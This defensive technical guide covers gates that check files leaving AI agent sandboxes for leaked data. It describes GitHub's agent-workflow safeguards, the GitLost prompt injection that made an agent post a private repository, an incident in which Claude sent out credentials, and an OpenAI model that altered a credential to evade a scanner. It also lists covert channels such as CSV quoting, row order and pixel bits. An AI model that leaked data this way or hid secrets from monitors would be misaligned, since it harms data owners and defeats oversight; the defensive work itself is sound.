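GitHub describes a related danger in its own design. The agent can write to the working folder, and a component that holds an access token later searches that folder for repositories. A repository's settings can make the version-control program Git run other programs. An attacker could get the agent to plant such settings and so run code in the process that holds the token. GitHub therefore allows the search to use only a Git command that reads one setting and starts no other programs. It also requires the component to check the destination against the list of approved repositories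 before using the search results.

Such a simple command is seldom available for documents and images, so the gate should run each parser in its own small sandbox, with no network connection, credentials or other files, and destroy that sandbox after one file. The parser returns a verdict in a fixed format, along with the new copy if it rebuilds the file. A separate program reads the verdict, compares hashes and releases the files. This program can be very short, which makes it much easier to meet Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to analyse.

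An isolated parser can still report that a file is clean if that file has taken it over. But isolation prevents the parser from fetching more data from the workspace, changing the verdict on another file or sending anything out itself. For sensitive deliveries, an owner could require clean reports from two unrelated parsers.

An organisation should also write as little custom code for the gate as it can. Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation software in its products was dependable, but that its custom network proxy failed.

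### GitHub Agentic Workflows as a full case

GitHub has published a detailed design of this type. The owner of a repository writes instructions in ordinary language, and an agent carries them out when something happens in the repository, such as a user opening an *issue* (a bug report or request that others can comment on). GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse legitimate channels.

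The agent has read-only access to the repository. To post a comment, it calls a tool that checks the request's format and records the request as a line in a file. After the agent exits, a separate AI agent checks the recorded requests for leaked secrets and malicious code. A job with write permission reads the file only after this check, then applies the limits, cleans the text and carries out the remaining requests. GitHub requires the jobs to pass the requests as a stored file, never over a network connection or through a shared folder. Even an attacker with full control of the agent cannot write to the repository directly.

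The specification, a working draft whose version 1.29.8 dates from 1 October 2026, sets these defaults for some common operations:

| Operation | Default maximum per run | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Create an issue | 1 | Title of 256 characters, text of 65,536 |
| Add a comment | 1 | 65,536 characters, 10 mentions of users, 50 links |
| Create a pull request | 1 | Title of 256 characters, text of 65,536 |
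| Remove labels | 3 | |
| Upload files | 10 | 10 megabytes per file |
| Create a code-scanning alert | No maximum | |

The workflow's author can change the maximum or remove it, although removing it should trigger a warning. If the agent exceeds a maximum, GitHub rejects every request of that type, so an agent that asks for four issues when the maximum is three gets none.

GitHub also restricts where the output goes. By default, a comment can go only to the issue or pull request that started the run, and the write job ignores any other number the agent supplies. The agent can choose the destination only if the author explicitly allows it, and can send output to another repository only if the author lists that repository by its exact name. For uploaded files, the write job computes the size, hash and final name itself instead of using the agent's report. Taking these choices away from the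 agent is more dependable than inspecting the choices it makes.

The cleaning step standardises the text's character encoding, removes four kinds of zero-width character and strips out hidden comments. It also removes links that don't use web or email addresses. But the defaults leave gaps:

- The specification filters web links by domain only if the author supplies a list, and the default list is empty.
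- It exempts code blocks from cleaning, because altering code could break it.
- Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has more invisible characters than the four that the step removes.

Some rules are also too loose for a gate against leaks. If a line in the request file is malformed, the write job skips it and processes the rest. Maximums apply to each run separately, so ten runs can post ten comments. An author can also set the AI check to warn instead of block, which lets a suspicious comment go out with a caution notice attached. The notice may help a reviewer, but it doesn't protect an owner whose key is in the comment.

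The limits mainly prevent spam and damage to the repository. Even with the automatic footer, a comment can hold at least 65,000 characters, or 325 customer records in plain text. At one comment per run, an agent could publish the whole table in 31 runs. If the author has enabled uploads, one run can release 100 megabytes, 50 times the size of the table. GitHub acknowledges that its threat model does not cover covert channels, so an owner who needs to limit them has to add that protection separately.

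Error messages can also leak data. When GitHub rejects a batch for exceeding its maximum, the error must list the titles of the rejected requests, and it goes into the run's log. A title is long enough to hold the key six times. If outsiders can read the log, the error may expose the text that the gate blocked. GitHub lists private data in a public log as a threat. The titles should go in an internal log instead.

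In July 2026, security researchers published an attack that separating reading from writing did not stop. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an outsider without an account in the organisation could obtain data from its private repositories by posting a crafted issue in its public one. In the test, the agent read a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment on the issue, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*.

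Levi calls this a critical vulnerability, while the Expert Insights headline blames a misconfigured agent. Both descriptions seem fair, because someone had given access to a private repository to an agent that took instructions from strangers, and the system allowed this. The current default limits also permit a single comment on the issue that started the run. The failure came earlier, when the agent received data that the readers of its output were not allowed to see.

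The current specification addresses this combination. GitHub added the exposure of private data to its list of threats on 29 September, twelve weeks after the disclosure reported in SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). By default, the gateway must now restrict public destinations whenever a workflow can process private data. A workflow's author can opt out, but GitHub then gives a warning or, in strict mode, refuses to prepare the workflow for running. The rule depends on what the agent could read rather than how the comment looks, so it would also apply to a comment with well-hidden data.

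### How the design relates to NIST's controls

Two controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue cover most of this set-up. AC-4, on information flow enforcement, requires a system to enforce approved authorisations for where information may flow, both within the system and between connected systems. The export gate does this for artifacts, using the list of permitted combinations of data, recipient and purpose as the authorisations.

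However, AC-4 lets the organisation decide what its flow policy contains. A company could perfectly enforce a policy that only lists approved addresses and still leak data. Cowork's original proxy enforced its list, and the files still reached an attacker. An assessor should therefore check both that the policy identifies the recipient, down to the account, and that the system enforces it.

SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at intervals they choose. It covers accidental as well as deliberate leaks. Closing the network and checking every artifact help prevent exfiltration. Testing requires regular attempts to get data out of the sandbox, because a new tool or allowlist entry can open a new exit.

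### What the boundary costs

The most obvious drawback of isolation is that the worker can do less. Without a network connection, it can't look up a fact, install a missing package or test its code against a live service. The owner has to predict these needs or accept that some tasks will fail. Strong isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic at first ran the whole Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, so any startup failure in the machine made Cowork unusable. It then moved the part that talks to the user and plans the work outside the machine and ran only code inside, so Claude can now help diagnose such failures. In exchange, Anthropic gave up a design in which nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception.

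The gate also causes delay. Nothing leaves until the worker has stopped, so the recipient cannot follow a draft as it develops, and a rejected delivery may mean running the whole task again. GitHub reduces this delay by checking some limits twice. The first check runs alongside the agent and flags, for example, a comment that is too long, so the agent can shorten it. GitHub cannot rely on a check that runs there, so the write job repeats it later. Isolation can also save time. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that denies network access by default, permission requests to users fell by 84%.

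A sandbox may hide the worker's activity from security teams. The monitoring software that many companies run on employees' computers to detect attacks cannot inspect Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. GitHub instead records activity at each boundary: network traffic at the firewall, model requests at the credential proxy and tool use at the gateway. Such records help investigators reconstruct a leak, but they may contain the same protected data as the workspace, so they need equally strict access rules.

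## Scanning and reviewing artifacts for protected data

After taking its snapshot, the gate can search all the text in the files, including hidden text and words inside pictures, for protected data. Detectors for this differ mainly in what the owner has to supply beforehand, which may be the format of a secret, the protected data itself, or a description of the task.

### Patterns and entropy

Many credentials have a recognisable form. For example, a provider might issue keys that start with the same three letters, followed by exactly 43 letters, digits or hyphens. A secret scanner holds a list of such forms, written as *regular expressions* (a compact notation for text patterns), and reports every string that fits one. The owner needs to know the format but not the secret. The key in the running example has no fixed prefix, so the scanner would need a broad rule such as "any 40 letters and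 digits in a row". That rule also matches the 40-character identifiers that Git often gives to saved versions of code.

Data-loss-prevention (DLP) tools use patterns to find personal data such as phone numbers. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) notes that Google Cloud DLP and Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, treat anything that matches a known pattern as sensitive. They could therefore flag a company's own switchboard number just as they would a customer's mobile number.

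Pattern rules can also fail for trivial reasons. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from a scanner's own rules and placed them in different surroundings, such as a settings file or a web address. The rules almost always worked, except on keys that ended in a hyphen, about a quarter of which the scanner missed entirely. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, had a different fault and missed six of nine credential types when certain ordinary punctuation marks directly followed the key. Both projects' own tests had passed because they always put the key in the same position. An owner should test the rules on the kinds of file the gate will handle.

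For secrets with no known format, scanners measure *entropy*, which is how evenly a string uses its different characters. If *pᵢ* is the share of the string taken up by the *i*-th character, the entropy in bits per character is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

*SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) sets a default entropy threshold of 3.5 bits. The word "confidential" scores 3.25, while a random 40-character key scores about 4.8. But a harmless 64-digit hexadecimal hash scores about 3.8 and would also raise an alarm. The threshold also misses short passwords, because a string of *n* characters cannot score more than log₂ *n*. A password of 11 characters or fewer therefore never reaches 3.5, however random it is.

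Entropy checks are better at finding long encoded blocks in human-readable text. They are of little use on a PNG image or a modern office document as stored on disk, because compression makes almost any file look random, so the gate has to unpack these files before checking them.

### Matching against the workspace

The owner of an export gate usually has an advantage over someone scanning the public internet, because the owner can give the gate the data it must protect. In *exact matching*, the gate lists the protected values, such as each customer's email address and account number, before the task starts. It standardizes them, for example by removing spaces and converting letters to lowercase, and stores a hash of each. It later standardizes and hashes the values in the artifact and checks for matches with the stored hashes.

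Storing hashes avoids keeping a second readable copy of the customer table, but an ordinary hash doesn't protect short values. There are only 100 million eight-digit account numbers, so someone who stole the hashes could hash every possible number and see which ones matched. The gate should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key that the owner stores elsewhere.

The worker could also hide the 40-character key inside a longer string, so the gate has to hash every run of 40 characters in the text. A match there is almost certainly a leak. A match on "Smith" or "4,000" is much weaker evidence, because many harmless reports contain them. The gate can ignore values that also appear in the sales table, and it can require two fields from the same customer record before it raises an alarm.

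Exact matching is less suitable for prose, because the worker may copy only part of a sentence. *Fingerprint matching* handles this by comparing hashes of short overlapping fragments. Suppose a confidential memo contains the sentence "Northgate Hospital cancelled its contract in March after a dispute", and the worker's report contains "Northgate Hospital cancelled its contract in March, which cut sales". If each fragment is four words long, the memo's ten words give seven fragments:

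| Fragment of the memo | Also in the report |
|---|---|
| northgate hospital cancelled its | Yes |
| hospital cancelled its contract | Yes |
| cancelled its contract in | Yes |
| its contract in march | Yes |
| contract in march after | No |
| in march after a | No |
| march after a dispute | No |

Four of the seven fragments match, so a gate that holds back any report matching more than half of a protected sentence's fragments would catch this one. Shorter fragments catch smaller copies but match more harmless text by chance. To save space, the gate could store only a quarter of the hashes, chosen by a fixed rule. It would then have about a 32% chance of storing none of the four matching hashes, but this risk is much smaller for longer copies.

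The method fails if the worker writes "Following a disagreement, Northgate ended its deal last spring", because this sentence reveals the same information as the memo but shares no four-word sequence with it.

### Canaries

A *canary* is a unique fake secret that the owner plants in the workspace. Nobody has a legitimate reason to copy it, so if it appears in an artifact, the worker has copied something it shouldn't have. Anthropic used one after the phishing exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's credentials. Staff were discussing the malicious prompt on Slack when someone pointed out that internal agents with access to Slack might pick it up, so the company added a canary string to the thread to detect this.

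In the running example, the owner could add ten fake customers to the table of 10,000. A worker that copied the whole table would copy all ten, but one that copied 500 records at random would have only about a 40% chance of including a fake. Using a hundred fakes would raise that chance to over 99%. The fakes should have zero sales, or the task should not use that table, so that they don't distort the real work. They also need to look like real customers, because a worker that recognises them can leave them out.

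A canary can also be a hidden mark in a real document. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) built such marks in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* to detect documents that someone uploads to an AI service. A filter checks each mark cryptographically, and the tests produced no false positives. The marks survived ordinary handling and routine cleaning. The best combination of marks survived 97% of deliberate attempts to remove it, but a bad combination survived none. A gate that uses hidden marks should look for them before it standardises the text.

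### Classifiers and language models

A classifier can find sensitive data without a list of values to search for. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that labels each piece of a text as ordinary or as one of eight kinds of sensitive data, such as a name, an account number or a secret. It was trained on labelled examples and can use the surrounding words as clues. It can run on a laptop, so the gate doesn't have to send artifacts to another company. To add a new kind of data, such as contract terms, the owner would have to train it further.

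A larger language model can instead follow a written policy. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) gives one a 106-line text file that specifies what is sensitive, what to block and how to decide some example cases. Changing the policy only requires editing the file.

A language model can also compare an artifact with the task, as the AI check in GitHub's agent workflows does. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model receives the workflow's instructions and the agent's output, and gives a yes-or-no answer for each kind of threat. The workflow's author can also add a conventional secret scanner. For the sales report, a gate could ask the model to list everything in the report that a summary of the 60 rows doesn't need. That might catch the sentence about Northgate's contract even if the worker has reworded it.

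By default, GitHub checks the work with the same AI engine that produced it. A different model seems safer because it is less likely to make the same mistakes. An artifact may also contain instructions aimed at the model that checks it. Park and colleagues tell their model to treat the text only as material to classify, which should reduce this risk but can't eliminate it. The model's approval should therefore never override an exact match.

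### Measured accuracy

*Recall* is the share of real leaks that a detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are real. Early results for secret scanners were poor. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine tools. The most precise reached 75% precision, and five were below 7%.

Precision is better in some newer tests, but scanners can still miss most secrets. Gorijala tested nine scanners on 198 values from code that one organisation's web applications send to browsers. A language model found most of the values, a second model checked them, and an analyst added others. These are four of the results:

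| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 86.8% | 79.8% | 24 |
| TruffleHog | 89.9% | 35.9% | 8 |
| SecretFinder | 4.3% | 31.8% | 1,402 |
| Nuclei | 100% | 3.5% | 0 |

Gorijala wrote SecretSifter and already knew which kinds of credential the organisation used, so the tool would probably do worse elsewhere. The test also counted 40 identifiers that are not secret on their own. Of the 198 values, 37 were encrypted settings, which none of the other eight scanners flagged. But after four of those scanners were given six extra rules, the best of the four did about as well as SecretSifter on the unencrypted values. An owner may gain more from writing rules for the company's own credentials than from switching scanners.

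A test's design can also change which scanner looks best. Mishra gave three scanners 400 generated keys of ten types, mixed with 700 harmless lines. Mishra's own scanner found every key but raised 17 false alarms, while Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised none. On 292,527 lines of real code, however, Mishra's scanner had the lowest false-alarm rate. TruffleHog found 67% of the keys when each was alone in a file, but all of them when a file held several. Mishra concludes that ten key types are too few to rank the tools.

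Results for personal data vary even more. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four DLP tools on 1,773 scanned documents annotated by hand. Presidio found 97% of the documents containing Social Security numbers, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. However, the annotators recorded eleven kinds of sensitive data, seven of which none of the tools could detect.

Presidio did much worse on *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a test with 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages and 51 kinds of personal data. It found 23% of the items written in full and 2% of partial ones such as "J. Smith". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are general language models, found 78% and 84% of the partial items. Text in images is harder still. *LeakageBench* (2026) tested eight detection tools that first had to convert document images to text, and each missed five to eight items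 per document on average.

Language models also depend on context to find secrets. A model from de Bourcy and colleagues had 75% precision and 96.5% recall on a test set of code containing credentials, scored on small pieces of text rather than whole secrets. In a separate synthetic test, it found 71% of secrets when the words just before them identified them, but only 36% without that clue. So it could easily miss a key that stands alone in a spreadsheet cell.

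Park and colleagues tested their policy on 927 prompts, built from different templates than those they used to write the policy. The model stopped 96.5% of the sensitive prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. With the same policy, three other models stopped between 64% and 90% of the sensitive prompts. All the prompts were ones people might send to a coding agent, so the results may not hold for finished reports and spreadsheets.

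*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) found that general models from 2025 wrongly flagged between 22% and 63% of safe documents, compared with 2% for the paper's own specially trained model. Newer models may do better, but an owner should test any detector on a few hundred of their own harmless files before letting it block deliveries.

### Why most alarms are false when leaks are rare

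Suppose 10,000 artifacts go through the gate and 10 of them leak. A detector with 95% recall catches 9.5 of the 10 on average. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless artifacts, it raises about 100 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 8.7%

Fewer than one alarm in eleven is real, even though the detector is right about 99% of the time.

*StepShield* (2026) does a similar calculation for methods of detecting rogue AI agents. Its best method, a language-model judge, caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones, so about 60% of its alarms were correct. But 8.1% of the cases in that test were rogue, 81 times the 0.1% share of leaks assumed here. The next table applies several detectors' rates to the same 10,000 artifacts.

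| Detector | Leaks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 1% false positives | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| Rates from Park and colleagues | 9.7 | 300 | 3.1% |
| Rates from *StepShield* | 9.5 | 559 | 1.7% |
| 95% recall, 0.1% false positives | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more here than raising recall. With perfect recall, the share of the first detector's alarms that are real would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

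The gate can block a delivery automatically if it finds the secret key or a canary, because these almost never match by accident. It can send weaker alarms to a reviewer, starting with those flagged with the most confidence. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), people checked 600 posts that a language model had flagged for revealing personal details about the owners of AI agents. The model was wrong about 12% of the posts it had flagged with high confidence and 41% of those with medium confidence.

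### When the worker changes the data

The recall figures come mostly from data that nobody was trying to hide. Pattern and matching detectors compare characters, so they can fail when the worker changes the characters but keeps the information. Changing one letter of a value gives it a completely different hash, and translating a sentence leaves few matching fragments. If the worker encrypts the data, a scanner can't search its content without the key. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had altered a credential so that a scanner no longer recognised it.

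Some changes that hide data from a scan are easy to reverse. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) removes hidden characters and converts text to a standard Unicode form before applying its pattern rules. This form merges many variants of the same letter but not look-alike letters from different alphabets, so the gate needs a separate table for those. One encoded block can contain another, so the gate should keep unpacking and decoding until nothing is left. If it reaches a set limit on depth or size first, it should block the file.

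The gate should also search the content as the recipient will see it. For a document, it should join text across neighbouring cells, lines and text boxes before searching. A program may assemble a value only while it runs, so the gate can run the program in a separate sandbox and search its output. This will miss any value that the program produces only under conditions the test run doesn't meet.

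Comparing artifacts can reveal leaks that are too small to notice in one file. The gate should check each delivery as a whole and also keep keyed hashes of the protected values it has already released to each recipient. One report that names three customers may be acceptable, but fifty such reports could name 150. For a recurring report, the gate can also compare each issue with the last and hold back any that has a new column or is suddenly twice as long.

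Another remedy is to review all of the worker's actions together, since steps that look harmless individually can combine to leak data. After the incident with the credential, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews a model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. An outside test on more cases would be stronger evidence.

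For the sales report, a monitor could raise an alarm if the worker opened the customer table, which it didn't need, and then wrote an unexplained block of characters. This would justify holding back the delivery even if no detector had found anything in the files. But a worker can also leak data without doing anything that looks suspicious in the log, so an alarm about the artifact itself should always stand, even if the log is clean.

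These methods still can't reliably find a key hidden in the order of a table's rows or in the lowest bits of an image's pixel values. If the recipient doesn't need the original row order or those bits, the gate can discard them without first detecting hidden data.

### What human reviewers can add

People are also unreliable as a last check. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts, and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The prompts were for actions such as running a command, rather than for releasing finished files. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so 93% is not an error rate. But a reviewer who approved 93% of the alarms in the base-rate example without looking would release nearly nine of the 9.5 leaks the detector caught.

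Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can work while the agent is still running, but it is too late once a client has the file. Reviewers therefore have to check files carefully before release, which is only realistic if they get few alerts.

Reviewers are useful because they understand the purpose of a delivery. Someone who knows the client can see that a sales summary has no reason to mention a lawsuit, or that a harmless-looking sentence identifies a particular hospital. But reviewers can't see hidden sheets, metadata or invisible characters in the normal view of a file, and nobody can tell by looking whether the order of the rows encodes a key, so their approval doesn't rule out leaks through these features.

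A review screen should make the decision as concrete as possible. It should show:

- the recipient, down to the account, and the declared purpose
- the file as the recipient will get it, after any cleaning or rebuilding
- each suspicious passage, next to the workspace data it matches
- hidden content, outside links and anything the gate could not open
- changes since the last version that went to the same recipient

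The review screen should not rely on the worker's description of the file, because a worker that is leaking data could describe it as safe. The screen also needs to make refusing a file as easy as approving it. When an alarm covers a whole table, the number of customers affected is more useful than a page of highlighted names.

The reviewer must have permission to see the protected data and should not be the person who asked for the file. The phished employee in Anthropic's exercise would probably have approved the result, because they had started the task and thought it was routine.

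## Rebuilding files to remove hidden data

To remove hidden data it has not found, the gate extracts the permitted content from the worker's file, writes it to a new file and discards the original. A hidden sheet in a spreadsheet, for example, is lost because it is not copied. Everfox, which sells filters for moving data between networks, calls this *content disarm and reconstruction* (CDR). Its product extracts a description of a PDF, immediately discards the original and builds a new PDF from the description.

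### How rebuilding works

An export gate can rebuild a file in four steps:

1. Open the worker's file in an isolated parser.
2. Copy the permitted content into a simple form, such as a list of headings and paragraphs or a grid of pixel values.
3. Check the simple form for length, permitted characters and sensible numbers.
4. Have a second program, which never opens the original, write a new file from the simple form.

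Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) lists similar steps and adds that a filter should treat embedded files the same way. A slide can contain a workbook that contains a picture with its own metadata. The gate has to rebuild the picture first, then the workbook, then the slide.

Companies mostly buy CDR products to keep malware out, so the settings may not suit an export gate. For example, a filter for incoming files can safely leave comments in a document, but a comment in an outgoing file could contain a customer record.

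Copying the permitted content, such as visible text and pictures, into a new file is safer than deleting the hidden parts, because deletion only works if somebody has thought of every hiding place. For example, in versions of Adobe's PDF editor Acrobat before Acrobat X, a user could follow every step for removing hidden data and still leave some in the layers of a diagram. According to *Redaction of PDF Files Using Adobe Acrobat Professional X*, Adobe then added a single button that removes metadata, attachments, scripts, hidden layers, search indexes, stored form data, review comments, remains of earlier saves and several other things.

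Rebuilding also removes data hidden in *polyglots*, files that are valid in two formats at once. One program may open such a file as a picture while another opens it as an archive. The new file contains only what the gate's picture reader extracted, so it doesn't include the archive.

Some cleaning is *lossless*, meaning that it changes nothing the recipient uses, such as removing the name of the program that made a chart. The gate can do this kind of cleaning to every file. Other cleaning, such as reducing the number of colours in a photograph, lowers quality, so the owner has to decide how much loss to accept.

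### Active wardens

Changing messages to destroy hidden ones is older than computers. In the Second World War, American postal censors shifted the hands of watches, replaced loose stamps and deleted the X's in lovers' letters. They also rephrased telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply asked whether he was dead or deceased, which suggests that the original wording was a code.

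In 1983 Simmons described the problem as two prisoners planning an escape while a warden reads their messages. A passive warden only looks for suspicious messages, while an *active warden* also alters them, which can disrupt a hidden code the warden never noticed.

*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) limits what a warden can safely change by *minimal requisite fidelity*, the amount of detail a message has to keep for honest users. In structured data, such as network traffic, the specification determines which details matter, so a warden can eliminate certain channels completely with high confidence. In unstructured data, the limit depends on what people can perceive. A CSV file is structured and a photograph is unstructured, so the gate can give a much stronger guarantee for the CSV file.

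A warden that can only add noise may need to add less than one would expect. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) show that the number of errors needed to break a hidden channel with no secret key grows no faster than the square root of the length of the data it hides in. By that rule, a picture with four times as many pixels needs only about twice as many errors. The rule doesn't help much against an attacker who has given the worker a key, for example in an injected instruction.

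*Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) proposes a warden that changes its behaviour over time so that the sender and receiver cannot predict it and adapt. This helps when a warden cannot clean everything. An export gate usually handles few enough files to apply every rule to each one, so it has less need to be unpredictable.

CDR tools apply the same idea to files. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes ImSan, which opens an image with the Python library Pillow and writes the picture to a new file without metadata. ImSan disarmed all 392 polyglots in a random sample. This is good evidence that it removes data stored around a picture, but not that it removes data hidden in the pixel values, which it copies.

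Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) dates the British National Cyber Security Centre's new guidance on moving data between networks to May 2026. The guidance describes a pipeline of functions that gradually builds confidence in the data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The centre is phasing out its older patterns for importing and exporting data, so an owner should not choose a product only because it follows the older principles.

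### What to keep in each format

The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, has published guides for people who write file filters. They deal with Office documents (2010), PDF (2011), JPEG (2012), GIF (2015), TIFF (2017) and PNG (2018), among others. The PNG guide goes through the elements of the format and covers three risks: hidden data, accidental disclosure and attacks on the program that opens the file. The guides are useful checklists, but they cannot include features that software companies have added since.

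The next table lists what a gate could do with the formats an AI worker is likely to produce.

| Format | Drop | Standardise | What the recipient loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Invisible and unapproved characters | Unicode form, spaces, line endings | Some symbols and emoji |
| CSV | Unlisted columns, blank rows, notes | Row and column order, quotation marks, number format | The worker's own sorting |
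| Office document | Comments, tracked changes, hidden content, properties, embedded files | Styles, internal names, order of parts | Formulas, editing history, editable charts |
| PDF | Attachments, hidden layers, form data, earlier saves, metadata | Fonts, page size, order of objects | Forms, bookmarks, signatures |
| Image | Metadata and anything outside the picture | Colour palette, compression settings | Camera details and sometimes exact colours |
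| Archive | Comments, links, encrypted or unlisted files | Names, order, dates, permissions | Original dates and permissions |
| Notebook | Outputs, attachments, run counts, metadata | Order of fields | Results, unless the recipient reruns the code |
| Code change | Earlier history, other branches, unapproved binary files | Formatting, author, date, commit message | The worker's intermediate steps |

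For plain text, the gate needs an approved character set for each language. English text can do without zero-width characters, but Persian uses one of them inside ordinary words. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes would remove a covert channel from an English report but ruin a Russian report. The gate can also hold back words that mix alphabets.

*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a pipeline that reduces scientific manuscripts to plain text before a language model or reviewer sees them. It removes white text on a white background, text of size zero, four invisible characters and embedded scripts. If a document's text layer differs from the visible page, which may be a sign of tampering, the pipeline flags it for a person to inspect. It logs what it removed and where, and never shows reviewers the log. An export gate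 should do the same, because a hidden passage may be evidence of an attempted leak even after the gate removes it.

Most spreadsheet programs display a value in a CSV file the same way with or without quotation marks around it. If the 60-row sales table has four columns, the worker can hide 240 bits by choosing whether to quote each value, which is just enough for the 238-bit key. The gate removes these choices by reading the values and writing them all out under the same quoting rule. It should also use a fixed number of decimal places and a single type of line ending.

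**Office documents.** Word files can mix text, tables, pictures and metadata, and the NSA warns in its redaction guidance that this complexity can expose information unintentionally. A chart pasted from a workbook may embed the whole workbook, and a cropped picture may keep the part that was cut off. The gate can avoid most of these problems by accepting only simple text with marked headings and tables, which it then puts into the company's own template. If it has to accept a workbook, it should copy the visible values into a new one without the formulas.

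Even security agencies often fail to remove sensitive data from the PDFs they publish. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (Adhatarao, 2021) examined 39,664 PDFs from 75 agencies. Only seven agencies cleaned any of their files, and 65% of the cleaned files still contained sensitive information. Adhatarao judged that only three agencies cleaned their files satisfactorily. This information includes authors' names and details of an agency's computer systems, which can help an attacker find employees who use outdated software.

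People also try to redact a PDF by putting a black rectangle over a name, which leaves the name in the file. Route Fifty's *In wake of TSA breach, a refresher on redacting PDFs* (2009) reports that the NSA listed this among the three most common redaction mistakes, along with covering or shrinking pictures and leaving metadata in place.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *An Examination of the Redaction Functionality of Adobe Acrobat Pro DC 2017* (2021) recommends Acrobat Pro for redaction, but tells organisations to verify first that the PDF was made with Acrobat, Distiller or Word. AI workers often make PDFs with programming libraries instead, so this advice may not cover them. It seems simpler for the gate to make the PDF itself from checked text. If it has to accept a finished PDF, it can convert each page to an image and build a new PDF from the images. This removes hidden layers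 and text under rectangles, but recipients can no longer search or copy the text, and screen readers cannot read it. Data hidden in the pixels may survive.

**Archives.** The gate should unpack an archive, rebuild each file and repack them with standard names, dates and permissions. It should also limit the unpacked size, because a tiny archive can expand to fill a disk. If the recipient doesn't need an archive, delivering the files separately is easier.

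**Notebooks.** A notebook combines code, explanations and the results of running the code. If the worker displayed the first rows of the customer table while testing, those rows can stay in the file even after the worker changes the code. Removing all outputs is safe, but many notebooks are meant to show results. The gate can instead keep the outputs the recipient needs and rebuild each one as a separate table or chart.

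Many notebooks use JSON, a text format that stores values under names called keys. A schema can specify which keys a file may contain and what type of value belongs under each. The NSA warns that checking a file against a schema is not enough to stop unauthorised data, because a permitted text field can still contain a secret. The gate has to scan the contents as well.

**Code changes.** The worker should hand over only its changes to a known version of the code, not a whole repository. The gate applies the changes to a clean copy and creates one new commit (a saved version in Git). A formatter can standardise spaces and line breaks, but it must not load settings or plug-ins that the worker supplied. It also cannot safely alter text inside quotation marks, because the code may depend on every character. The gate can reject unapproved characters in quoted text and run the tests in a separate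 sandbox. The worker could still hide data in its choice of variable names and the wording of comments.

### Metere's monitor for text

Metere describes a more ambitious cleaner for the messages, images and sound that an agent sends. The cleaner applies ten techniques to outgoing text. Nine are stages that run in a fixed order, and each can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel the text. The tenth, cover traffic, runs alongside them. If a stage crashes while enforcing its rules, the monitor blocks the message.

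| Technique | What it does | Default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Canonicalizer | Removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, standardises Unicode and sorts JSON keys | Enforces |
| Taint tracker | Blocks credentials and values marked as sensitive | Enforces |
| Entropy scanner | Estimates how much encoded data the text could hold | Flags only |
| Replay sentinel | Looks for repeated messages with only cosmetic changes | Flags only |
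| Noise injector | Standardises runs of spaces and punctuation | Flags only |
| Semantic scrambler | Replaces synonyms, contractions and active or passive forms with one standard choice | Flags only |
| LLM scrambler | Has a language model rephrase the message | Flags only |
| Timing scrambler | Adds a random delay | Flags only |
| Behavioural invariants | Limits the rate and volume of messages and can release them at fixed intervals | Flags only |
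| Cover traffic | Sends filler messages to hide the real pattern | Off |

The order matters because the later stages should receive standardised text, and the detectors need to check that text before the rewriting stages change it. The two wording scramblers are alternatives, so a deployment uses at most one. A budget uses the entropy scanner's estimates to limit how much suspicious data can go to each destination.

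In the default mode, only changes that Metere considers lossless take effect immediately. An organisation first studies what the other stages would have done to its normal messages, then decides which to turn on. This avoids breaking legitimate messages on the first day but leaves several channels open.

Metere built working encoders that hid random secrets in harmless messages and decoders that tried to recover them afterwards.

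| Channel | Default mode | All stages enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters and text-direction controls | Closed | Closed |
| Look-alike letters | Closed | Closed |
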